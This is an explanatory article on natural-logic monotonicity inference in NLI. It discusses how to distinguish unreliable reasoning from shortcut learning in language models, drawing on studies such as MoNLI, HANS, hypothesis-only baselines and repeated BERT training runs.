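# Do language models that fail natural logic tests reason unreliably or rely on shortcuts?

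## Natural language inference and the logic of word replacement

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors", and returns a label for the relation between them. Researchers adopted the task as a benchmark because they expected that a system could score well only by working out what the sentences mean.

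Language models do well on the standard natural language inference (NLI) benchmarks, but many have done badly on a narrow class of NLI problems in which the premise and hypothesis differ by only one word or phrase. "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran", but "No puppies ran" does not entail "No dogs ran". With "no", the entailment goes the other way, from "No dogs ran" to "No puppies ran". The rules for such replacements belong to natural logic, a system for drawing inferences directly on sentences without translating them into a formal language. Models that fail might have learned these rules but apply them unreliably, or they might never have learned them. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires a fairly exact account of the rules.

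### Labels and training data

The task usually has three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. The crowd workers who wrote most of the available examples followed looser instructions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed each worker a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Workers could rely on "what you know about the world" as well as on the caption, so entailment in this data is closer to a safe conclusion than to a strict logical consequence.

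The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) later introduced MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way from ten genres of written and spoken English. The two corpora became the usual training sets for NLI models.

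Tests of word replacement mostly use only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, call this the simplest formulation of the task, and the first three RTE competitions used it. Converting three-label data means merging contradiction and neutral into non-entailment, which removes one source of disagreement about labels. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. Otherwise the pair is neutral, but with two labels it is a non-entailment either way. Merging the labels also changes the baseline, since a system that always answers "non-entailment" scores 66% on two-label SNLI.

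These tests also use a stricter definition of entailment. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, which introduced the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) told annotators that the hypothesis must be true "under any situation that the premise describes". A model trained on SNLI and tested on MED is therefore tested with a slightly different definition of entailment from the one it learned.

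### Upward and downward monotone contexts

The formal account treats a sentence with a gap in it as a function. Put "puppies" into "Some ___ ran" and the output is a sentence. The account also needs an ordering, written ≤, which has one reading for phrases and another for sentences. Between phrases, x ≤ y means that x is at least as specific as y, so "puppies" ≤ "dogs" and "movie ticket" ≤ "ticket". Between sentences it means that x entails y. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, then define two kinds of function:

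- f is upward monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y);
- f is downward monotone if x ≤ y implies f(y) ≤ f(x).

"Some ___ ran" is upward monotone, and a more general noun preserves its truth. "No ___ ran" is downward monotone, and a more specific noun does. Arithmetic has both kinds of function: 7 + x keeps the order of its inputs, while −x reverses it, which is why 3 < 4 but −4 < −3. (Logicians also speak of the "monotonicity of entailment", a different notion on which adding premises never cancels a conclusion.)

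Determiners such as "every" and "some" take two arguments, a noun and a verb phrase, and can affect them differently. In the table, A stands for the things the noun describes and B for the things the verb phrase describes.

| Determiner | Noun (first argument) | Verb phrase (second argument) | The sentence is true when |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward | all the As are Bs |
| some | upward | upward | at least one A is a B |
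| no | downward | downward | no A is a B |
| most | neither | upward | the As that are Bs outnumber the As that are not |
| exactly n | neither | neither | the number of As that are Bs is n |

Each profile follows from the truth condition beside it. If all the As are Bs, then any smaller group of As are Bs too, and all the As belong to any larger group that contains the Bs, so "every" is downward in its noun and upward in its verb phrase. "Most" does not support replacing its noun in either direction. Suppose that, of ten dogs, the six adults bark and the four puppies do not. Then "Most dogs bark" is true, but "Most puppies bark" is false. The step from puppies to dogs can also fail. With "exactly", neither argument allows a replacement. "Exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "Exactly one man ran", because a second man may have run slowly, and the converse fails because the only runner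 may have been slow.

Some entries in such tables are open to dispute. Yanaka and colleagues list "few" as downward in both arguments, while Icard and Moss list it as neither upward nor downward in its noun. Each answer fits a different meaning of the word. If "few lawyers smoke" means that the number of lawyers who smoke is small, it follows that few tax lawyers smoke. If it means that smokers are a minority among lawyers, the inference fails, because the lawyers who smoke might be the only tax lawyers.

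### Working out polarity

An operator is a word that fixes a direction for its arguments. Most sentences contain more than one operator, and their directions combine. The polarity of a position is the combined direction of all the operators that scope over it. Icard and Moss use "monotonicity" for a semantic property of a function and "polarity" for a syntactic mark on a place in a sentence. Deciding whether a replacement preserves truth takes four steps.

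1. Find the operators. Determiners are the best known, but Yanaka and colleagues also list as downward the negations "not" and "never", verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", nouns such as "lack of", adverbs such as "rarely", the preposition "without", and "if" and "when".
2. Find the scope of each operator, the stretch of the sentence that it governs, and note which operators govern the position where the replacement happens.
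3. Start from upward and flip the direction once for every downward operator governing the position. An even number of flips leaves it upward and an odd number leaves it downward. If the position lies in an argument that is neither, such as the noun of "most", it has no polarity.
4. Compare the old phrase with the new one. A more general phrase in an upward position gives entailment, and so does a more specific phrase in a downward position. The opposite combinations give non-entailment.

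Yanaka and colleagues give the example "Every person bought a movie ticket". The noun "person" is in the first argument of "every", so it gets one flip and is downward. "Movie ticket" is in the second argument of "every" and under "a", which are both upward positions, so it gets no flips. Replacing "person" with the more specific "young person" therefore preserves truth, as does replacing "movie ticket" with the more general "ticket". Together, the two replacements give the valid conclusion "Every young person bought a ticket". "Every person bought a cheap movie ticket" does not follow, because it puts a more specific phrase in an upward position.

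In "Not all new workers joined for a dinner", "all" is downward in its noun, but "not" flips everything after it, so "new workers" is flipped twice and is upward again. Dropping "new" makes the phrase more general, so the sentence entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner". If some new worker stayed away, then some worker stayed away. "Dinner" is in the upward argument of "all", so only "not" flips it, which makes it downward. It can therefore be replaced with something more specific, and the sentence entails "Not all new workers joined for a French dinner". A reader who applied the profile of "all" and forgot the "not" would get both answers wrong.

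The same calculation can start from the replaced word and work outwards, as MacCartney and Manning do with "Nobody can enter without pants". "Pants" is more specific than "clothes". "Without" reverses this order, so "without clothes" is more specific than "without pants". "Can" keeps the order the same and "nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

Scope is the hard part of the procedure. In "The boy who did not eat saw a puppy", the negation governs only "eat", so "puppy" stays upward, and counting negative words would give the wrong direction. Sometimes the wording leaves the scope ambiguous. van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, gives the example "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the ordinary reading, "dragon" is upward, so the sentence implies that no mortal man can slay every animal. On the strained reading, where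 each dragon is such that no mortal man can slay it, "dragon" is downward.

The last step requires knowing what words mean rather than how the sentence is structured, and it also has exceptions. Adding an adjective usually makes a phrase more specific, but MacCartney and Manning note that a "former student" is not a kind of student, and that deleting "alleged" from "alleged spy" leaves a phrase with no fixed logical relation to the original.

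Unlabelled text also carries some evidence about which words reverse the direction of inference. Words such as "any", "ever" and "at all" occur almost only in downward positions, so "No one found any evidence" is good English but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. The match is imperfect, since questions allow these words too. Still, Icard and Moss report that Danescu and colleagues used the pattern in 2009 to identify downward operators automatically, with 80% precision, and found many that earlier inventories had missed. A model trained on such text may still not use this evidence when it judges entailment.

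### From syllogisms to software

Van Benthem traces the theory to Aristotle's syllogisms and to the medieval doctrine of distribution, which sorted contexts by whether a statement was about "all of P" or "none of P" and so licensed both upward and downward replacements. Traditional logicians lacked a dependable account of sentences with several quantifiers. Modern predicate logic supplied one in the nineteenth century, but its formulas no longer followed the surface form of the sentence. In the 1980s van Benthem proposed returning to the surface form. His marking algorithm labels the whole sentence as positive and passes the label down to the parts, flipping it wherever a part is the argument of a downward operator.

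Sánchez Valencia's *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar* (1991) developed the proposal into a proof system. He used a grammar that treats words as functions applied to other words, so that a sentence's grammatical analysis also fixes its polarity marks. He proved that positions marked positive are upward monotone and those marked negative are downward monotone. He also observed that the roughly 75 inference rules in an earlier system by Suppes reduce to one pattern, in which an expression is replaced by one with a larger denotation in upward positions and a smaller denotation in downward positions.

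The resulting calculus handled only containment, where one phrase is more general than another. It could not infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat", because that inference depends on cats and poodles excluding each other. MacCartney and Manning added exclusion, for a total of seven relations between phrases, and built the theory into a program called NatLog. On FraCaS, a suite of 346 inference problems sorted by linguistic phenomenon, NatLog reached 70% accuracy on the single-premise problems and answered all but one of those about quantifiers correctly. Its accuracy was only 59% on the longer, more natural texts of the third RTE competition, since many of those problems depend on paraphrase or on reasoning about time. Icard and Moss later restated the core calculus with exact definitions and proved it complete, meaning that its rules derive everything that follows from the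 monotonicity information alone.

### Why this fragment suits diagnosis

Natural logic covers a small part of what people infer from sentences, as NatLog's uneven scores show. This narrow scope is an advantage for finding out what a model has learned. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* that the correct label usually depends on only two things: the monotonicity of the context and the relation between the swapped phrases. An experimenter can vary one and keep the other fixed.

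The labels are also computable. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a program that puts an upward or downward arrow on each word of a sentence and then generates sentences that the original entails. It marks "schoolgirls" as downward in "All schoolgirls are on the train", so it treats "All happy schoolgirls are on the train" as an entailment. Hu, Chen and Moss (2019) built a related system that handles every monotonicity inference in FraCaS and is deterministic once it has a parse of the sentence. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (2021) describes a program that assigns the arrows from a different kind of parse. SNLI, by contrast, takes its labels from human annotators. Where Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments on a pair, they accepted any label with at least three, and all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. A computed label can still be wrong if the parser gets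 the scope wrong, and there is no disagreement between annotators to reveal the error.

The logic also has a gap, because the definition of an upward monotone function guarantees that a replacement in one direction preserves truth, but not that the opposite replacement fails to. Rozanova and colleagues close the gap by writing "if and only if" into their definition. That is reasonable for ordinary sentences, but it fails for odd ones that stay true whatever noun fills the blank.

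An inference can become invalid even when the word overlap between premise and hypothesis stays the same. "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran", but the entailment fails if the two sentences are swapped. It also fails if "some" becomes "no" in both sentences and the order is kept. MacCartney and Manning raised this problem with the NLI systems of their day, many of which measured how similar the two sentences were. Their example had a premise about "every firm polled" and a hypothesis about "every big company in the poll". Replacing "every" with "some" or "most" in both makes the inference invalid but doesn't change the similarity, so a system that relies on shared words can't distinguish the versions.

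Few examples in standard training data require the word-replacement rule. Williams and colleagues found that a hypothesis differs from its premise by adding, substituting or moving a single word in 1.6% of SNLI pairs and 1.2% of MultiNLI pairs. A model can therefore score well on either corpus whether or not it has learned the rule, so researchers built dedicated sets such as MED and MoNLI to test for it. Because the rule applies to any combination of operators and nouns, it is also a natural test of systematicity, the ability to handle new arrangements of known parts.

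The pattern of errors can help distinguish a shortcut from random guessing. A model that ignores operators and answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general wording will get the upward pairs right and the downward pairs wrong, whereas random guessing would produce mistakes on both.

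## What unreliable reasoning and shortcut use each predict

A model that accepts the step from "No puppies ran" to "No dogs ran" has made a mistake, but one mistake doesn't reveal its cause. There are four main candidates:

1. The model has the rule for "no" but applies it inconsistently. This is unreliable reasoning, and the errors should vary with the complexity of the sentence, its wording or chance.
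2. The model uses a surface cue in place of the rule. It might answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains the more general word, whatever the operator. This is a shortcut.
3. The training data never distinguished the rule from its rivals. This is a training gap.
4. The model answers a different question from the one that the test scores.

Unreliable reasoning and shortcut use describe what a model does when it answers, and a training gap is a claim about how it came to do that, so a shortcut and a training gap often occur together. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reports only 38 examples in SNLI with negation in both sentences. Even a pair with two negations may not teach a model how negation works. "The man is not asleep" entails "The man is not sleeping", but a model that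 ignored "not" would also get this right, because "asleep" and "sleeping" mean the same thing.

A shortcut can produce consistent answers. A model that always ignores "no" may give the same answer however the sentence is phrased, and it will be wrong about every downward pair whose words it has learned. Its answers are unreliable in the everyday sense, but the process that produces them is regular.

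Training can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one intended. A model trained on SNLI, which uses a looser notion of entailment, may accept a conclusion that is very likely when the test requires one that must follow. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions that vision models may similarly "misunderstand" which features they should report. For a few items, such as those with "few", people dispute the answer scored as correct.

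### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, drew the standard distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of the language in actual situations. Memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention affect performance, so speakers often make false starts and break rules they know well. Chomsky allowed that such errors might be "random or characteristic", so a recurring mistake doesn't by itself prove that the speaker lacks the knowledge.

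Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas one who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Researchers can tell these two kinds of failure apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at puppet shows in which unsupported objects float, which suggests that poor motor control was hiding what they knew. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but not the syntax.

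Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard "under fair testing conditions". They describe three obstacles that could hide this capacity in a language model:

- The test may demand an extra skill, such as explaining a judgment that the model could otherwise make.
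- The model may have too little computation available, for instance because it must answer without writing out intermediate steps.
- One internal process may interfere with another.

On a monotonicity test, a model that is short of computation should do worst on sentences with several operators. Interference would mean that a model contains both the polarity rule and a shortcut, and that the shortcut often overrides the rule. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) provide a precedent. In work by Nanda and colleagues, cited by Millière and Rathkopf, a network had already formed a general algorithm while memorised answers were still lowering its test score.

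*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) similarly proposes identifying a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance with its replies to prompts. This suits grammar better than entailment. A grammatical sentence should be more probable than an ungrammatical version of it, but no single string's probability measures whether one sentence follows from another.

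With this many excuses available, someone defending a model's competence could explain away any failure. Interference is the most flexible excuse, since a model could get every downward item wrong and still be credited with a rule that something else suppresses. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that interference merely shows the competence to be fragile. They reply that the general mechanism exists and that researchers can isolate it, which is a good answer where someone has actually done so. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly allows us to keep attributing an ability after a failure only if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the absence of the ability. For a natural logic test, that means naming the obstacle and predicting what will happen when it is removed.

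*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should discount human errors as mere performance but count model errors in full. This is a reason to judge humans and models by the same standard, but it doesn't show that any particular model has the rule.

### How shortcuts arise

The standard account of shortcuts, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), sorts decision rules by how far they generalise. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut also works on new data from the same source, which is what standard benchmarks usually contain, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

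Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one based on location and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended cue, so this was both a shortcut and a training gap.

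When the data don't settle which rule a network learns, Geirhos and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. It depends on the network's architecture, the training examples, the measure of error and the procedure used to minimise that error. A convolutional network would not have learned the star-and-moon shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. The usual training procedures also favour simple functions. "The more general sentence follows" is simpler than the same rule with a reversal for "no", so this account predicts that a model will learn the simpler rule unless enough examples count against it.

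On this account the model does generalise, but in an unintended direction, by applying a rule that works for "some" to sentences with "no". Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers never credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. They had surprising successes in mind, such as rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Applied to failures, their advice makes a shortcut the default explanation, whereas Millière and Rathkopf warn against inferring too quickly that competence is missing. It helps to work out what each explanation predicts before looking at the scores.

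These predictions depend on the test's design. In the star-and-moon test, location carried no information, so a network that relied on it scored at chance. On downward items, relying on the more general word always gives the wrong answer, so a model that does so consistently should score below chance.

### The score patterns

Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI, a dataset that shows how such a test works. They took sentences from SNLI, replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet (a database of word relations), and used each pair of sentences in both orders. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse order is a non-entailment. Deleting "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels. Because both orders are used, each word pair gives one entailment and one non-entailment, so the labels are balanced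 both with and without "not".

Geiger and colleagues also wrote a procedure that solves the whole set. It finds the relation between the swapped words, checks whether "not" is present, and reverses the relation if it is. A model might go wrong in finding the relation or in reversing it, and comparing upward with downward items helps separate these two errors.

Let a be the model's accuracy on upward items, where the word relation is not reversed, and let D be its accuracy on downward items built from the same word pairs. A model that follows the rule reverses the relation on every downward item, so it gets the item right exactly when it has the word relation right, and D = a. A model that ignores polarity gives each downward item the answer it would give to the upward version. The correct labels are swapped, so it is right only when it has the word relation wrong, and D = 1 − a.

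Between these extremes is a model that reverses the relation with probability q. It can be right in two ways. It may know the relation and reverse it, with probability qa, or it may have the relation wrong and fail to reverse it, with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). Adding these gives

D = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

| What the model does with downward items | Accuracy on them | Example with a = 90% |
|---|---|---|
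| Always reverses the relation | a | 90% |
| Reverses it with probability q | qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) | 74% if q = 0.8 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "non-entailment" | 50% | 50% |
| Never reverses the relation | 1 − a | 10% |

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of q from two published scores:

q = (D − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

If a is above 50%, D can fall below 50% only when q is below one half. A model that scores far below chance on downward items is therefore failing to reverse the relation most of the time, which occasional lapses can't explain. Geiger and colleagues similarly concluded from their models' below-chance scores that the models were predicting the wrong label fairly reliably. But the score alone doesn't rule out that a model has the rule and some other process almost always suppresses it.

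The estimate assumes that the labels are balanced and that the upward and downward items use the same word relations. MoNLI has 1,476 items without a downward operator and 1,202 with one, so they can't match one for one, and the formula fits it only approximately. The estimate also assumes that the model knows the word relations equally well in both contexts, never reverses them in upward ones, and reverses them in downward ones independently of whether it has them right. If a is 90% and the model reverses half the downward items, but only ones whose words it knows, it scores 60% on the downward items, where the formula gives 50%. An estimate of q below 0 or above 1 is a sign that an assumption has failed or the sample is small.

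Estimating q reliably also requires a high upward score. If a is 60%, every possible value of q gives a downward score between 40% and 60%, and any sampling error in D becomes five times as large in the estimate of q. At a = 50%, the formula can't be used to estimate q, because a model that can't tell which word is more general is guessing, and reversing a guess leaves it just as likely to be right.

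Even an accurate q is only an average. A value of 0.8 could mean that the model fails to reverse one item in five at random. It could also mean that the model always reverses after four of five equally common operators and never after the fifth, which would be a gap in what it has learned rather than unreliable reasoning. A value of 0.5 is even harder to interpret, because guessing and always answering "non-entailment" both produce it. Separate scores for each label would reveal a constant answer (0% on entailments and 100% on non-entailments), and scores for each operator and word pair would show whether the errors cluster.

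Scoring entailments and non-entailments separately also helps to detect a model that judges plausibility instead of entailment. Such a model might handle polarity correctly and accept every real entailment, but also accept 40% of the non-entailments because they seem plausible. It would score 80% on both upward and downward items, the same as a rule-following model with a weak vocabulary, but all its errors would be on non-entailments.

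### Evidence beyond the scores

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) treats a model's performance as competent when the relevant properties of the input cause its behaviour and changes to other properties do not affect it. By this standard, a competent model's answer on word replacement should change when the word relation or the polarity changes, and stay the same when only the phrasing changes.

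One test is to reword the problem without changing its logic, for example by turning "No puppies ran" into "Not a single puppy ran". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable, and reports that rephrasing a prompt can change the answer even when the logic stays the same. Such instability is evidence against a shortcut that depends only on which word is more general. It doesn't prove that the model has the rule, because a shortcut that depends on the word "no" would also fail when "no" is removed. Rerunning the identical prompt is less informative, since a model set to give its most probable answer will normally repeat itself whether or not it has the rule.

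The complementary test keeps the swapped words and changes the operator. If a model gives the same answer after "some" becomes "no", it is ignoring polarity on that item. A changed answer is harder to interpret. "Some puppies ran" entails "Some dogs ran", but "No puppies ran" does not entail "No dogs ran", so a model that answers "non-entailment" to every sentence with "no" will also change its answer correctly. The test therefore needs both orders of each pair. "No dogs ran" entails "No puppies ran", so the same model gets the reversed item wrong.

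Further training can test for a training gap. If a model learns from a modest number of negated examples and then handles word pairs it never saw under negation, missing examples probably caused the earlier failure. This shows that the model could learn the rule, but it doesn't show that the model already had it. Firestone describes image classifiers that relied on texture until researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape identified the object. The classifiers then used shape, which Firestone takes to show that they were capable of doing so all along. They were capable of learning to use shape, but before the extra training they would still have called a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

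A failure that persists after suitable training suggests that the data is not the cause. Firestone cites a study in which nine image networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. People learn one such problem from six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless called their evidence from retraining weak, because solving a generalisation task has no formal connection with having any particular internal structure. In the preprint of their article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call looking inside the model the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle is lowering its score. A probe can show that a model's internal states carry information about polarity, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. If the model has the rule but applies it unreliably,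 changing the internal state that represents polarity should flip its answer on the items where the rule is working. If the model relies on a shortcut that ignores polarity, the same change should make no difference. If a competing process is suppressing the rule, blocking that process should raise the downward score.

These predictions can turn out to be false, which answers much of the worry about excuses. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about the internal source of an error needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it and clear criteria for success or failure. If no one can locate a supposedly suppressed rule, and attempts to release it improve nothing, then saying the model suppresses the rule explains its errors no better than saying it lacks the rule.

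## Shortcuts that standard inference datasets teach

Several simple shortcuts work well on SNLI and MultiNLI because of how people wrote the sentences. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns models trained directly on these two datasets. It is old but still relevant, because most of the early failures on natural logic tests came from models trained this way.

### The habits of crowd workers

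Many workers found the same quick ways of writing their three hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how strongly each word in a hypothesis was associated with each label, and inferred the habits from the results:

- For an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument") or an exact number with "some" or "at least".
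- For a neutral hypothesis, they added a modifier such as "tall" or "sad", or a cause or purpose.
- For a contradiction, they used a negation such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or described the people as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

SNLI's instructions to annotators probably encouraged some of these patterns. In the worked example, the entailed hypothesis described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and the neutral hypothesis said that puppies were running "to catch a stick".

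Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since SNLI has about equal numbers of each label, a hypothesis with only premise words is an entailment about 96% of the time (8.8 ÷ (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)).

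The data contain very few pairs where replacing "dog" with "animal" makes the inference fail. This doesn't make any single label wrong, since a dog is an animal and the sentence about an animal does follow.

### Predicting labels without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than always choosing the most common label. In 2018 three groups trained such classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that uses words and pairs of adjacent words as input. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*) adapted the neural network InferSent and ran it on ten datasets. Tsuchiya (*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*) used Naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence.

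| Study | Dataset | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MultiNLI | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Negation words were among the strongest cues. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 84% of the hypotheses with "no" were contradictions.

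The comparison with SICK suggests that free writing was a major source of the cues. SICK also describes everyday scenes, but its creators made the sentences by applying hand-written rules to existing ones, and the classifier did no better than the baseline on it. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) likewise reports no link between negation and non-entailment, and little or none between length and label, in pairs converted from questions and answers. But free writing can't be the only source, because Poliak and colleagues beat the baseline on six of their ten datasets, including some whose hypotheses weren't freely written. Some of that success came from ordinary knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

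Models that saw the premise also benefited from the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that fastText had got right and items it had got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Tsuchiya replaced every premise word with a symbol for "unknown word", and one network that normally scored 76.8% still scored 54.1%. But the models got most items right even in Gururangan's second group, where fastText had chosen the wrong answer from the hypothesis, so they must have been using the premise to some extent.

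Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the cues. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on data written by GPT-4. Newer datasets often include a hypothesis-only check, but the checks vary in quality. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise and presents this as a sign of robustness, because random guessing would give 33%. But a score below 33% doesn't rule out cues in the hypotheses, because F1 combines precision and recall and can be low even when accuracy is at chance. On balanced data, a model that always answers "neutral" has 33% accuracy but an average F1 of only 17%.

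### HANS

Hypothesis-only tests can't detect cues that depend on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were accepting any hypothesis that reused the premise's words. They described three versions of this shortcut and built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which each would fail in a predictable way. One of the models they tested was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. After they trained it on MultiNLI, it scored 84% on that dataset's own test set.

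| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Example where it fails | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
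| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. That makes 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being odd. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training set.

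A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% in the first column of scores and 0% in the second, and BERT came close. Occasional lapses in applying a correct rule wouldn't produce such lopsided errors. Crowd workers' errors on HANS were more balanced, with scores of 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, for an average of 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT didn't always follow the heuristics. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge". Other work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to handle verb agreement. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI how it bears on inference.

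They counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training set that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". A model can label these 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, without giving up the first.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored about 100% in all six categories. To test whether it had merely memorised the templates, they withheld some of them from training, with mixed results. In one run they withheld every pair whose hypothesis was a clause introduced by a word such as "unless" or "because". BERT's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on the non-entailments ("Unless the senators ran, ...") but fell from 100% to 3% on the entailments ("Because the banker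 ran, ..."). It went from often labelling such clauses as entailed to almost always labelling them as not entailed, whatever the introducing word meant.

### A hundred training runs

HANS scores also depend heavily on chance during training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

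| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailments | 5% | 55% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| of these, passives | 0% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence, non-entailments | 1% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent, non-entailments | 3% | 24% |

On MultiNLI, pairs of runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the items. Readers could not have told from the ordinary scores which runs could handle a swapped subject and object.

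These differences are between models, so they don't show unreliable reasoning, which is inconsistency within one model. A run that accepts "The lawyer called the judge" will normally do so every time. The runs learned different rules because the training data fit more than one. The training procedure was therefore unreliable, and the cause looks like a gap in the training data.

Some runs may also have been inconsistent from one sentence to the next, since an average of 55% doesn't rule that out. But later evidence suggests that the runs had learned different kinds of solution, rather than the same rule with different amounts of noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that did well on lexical overlap and runs that did badly lie in separate basins. A basin is a region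 of weights where training error stays low, so moving from one basin to another means passing through models that do the task worse.

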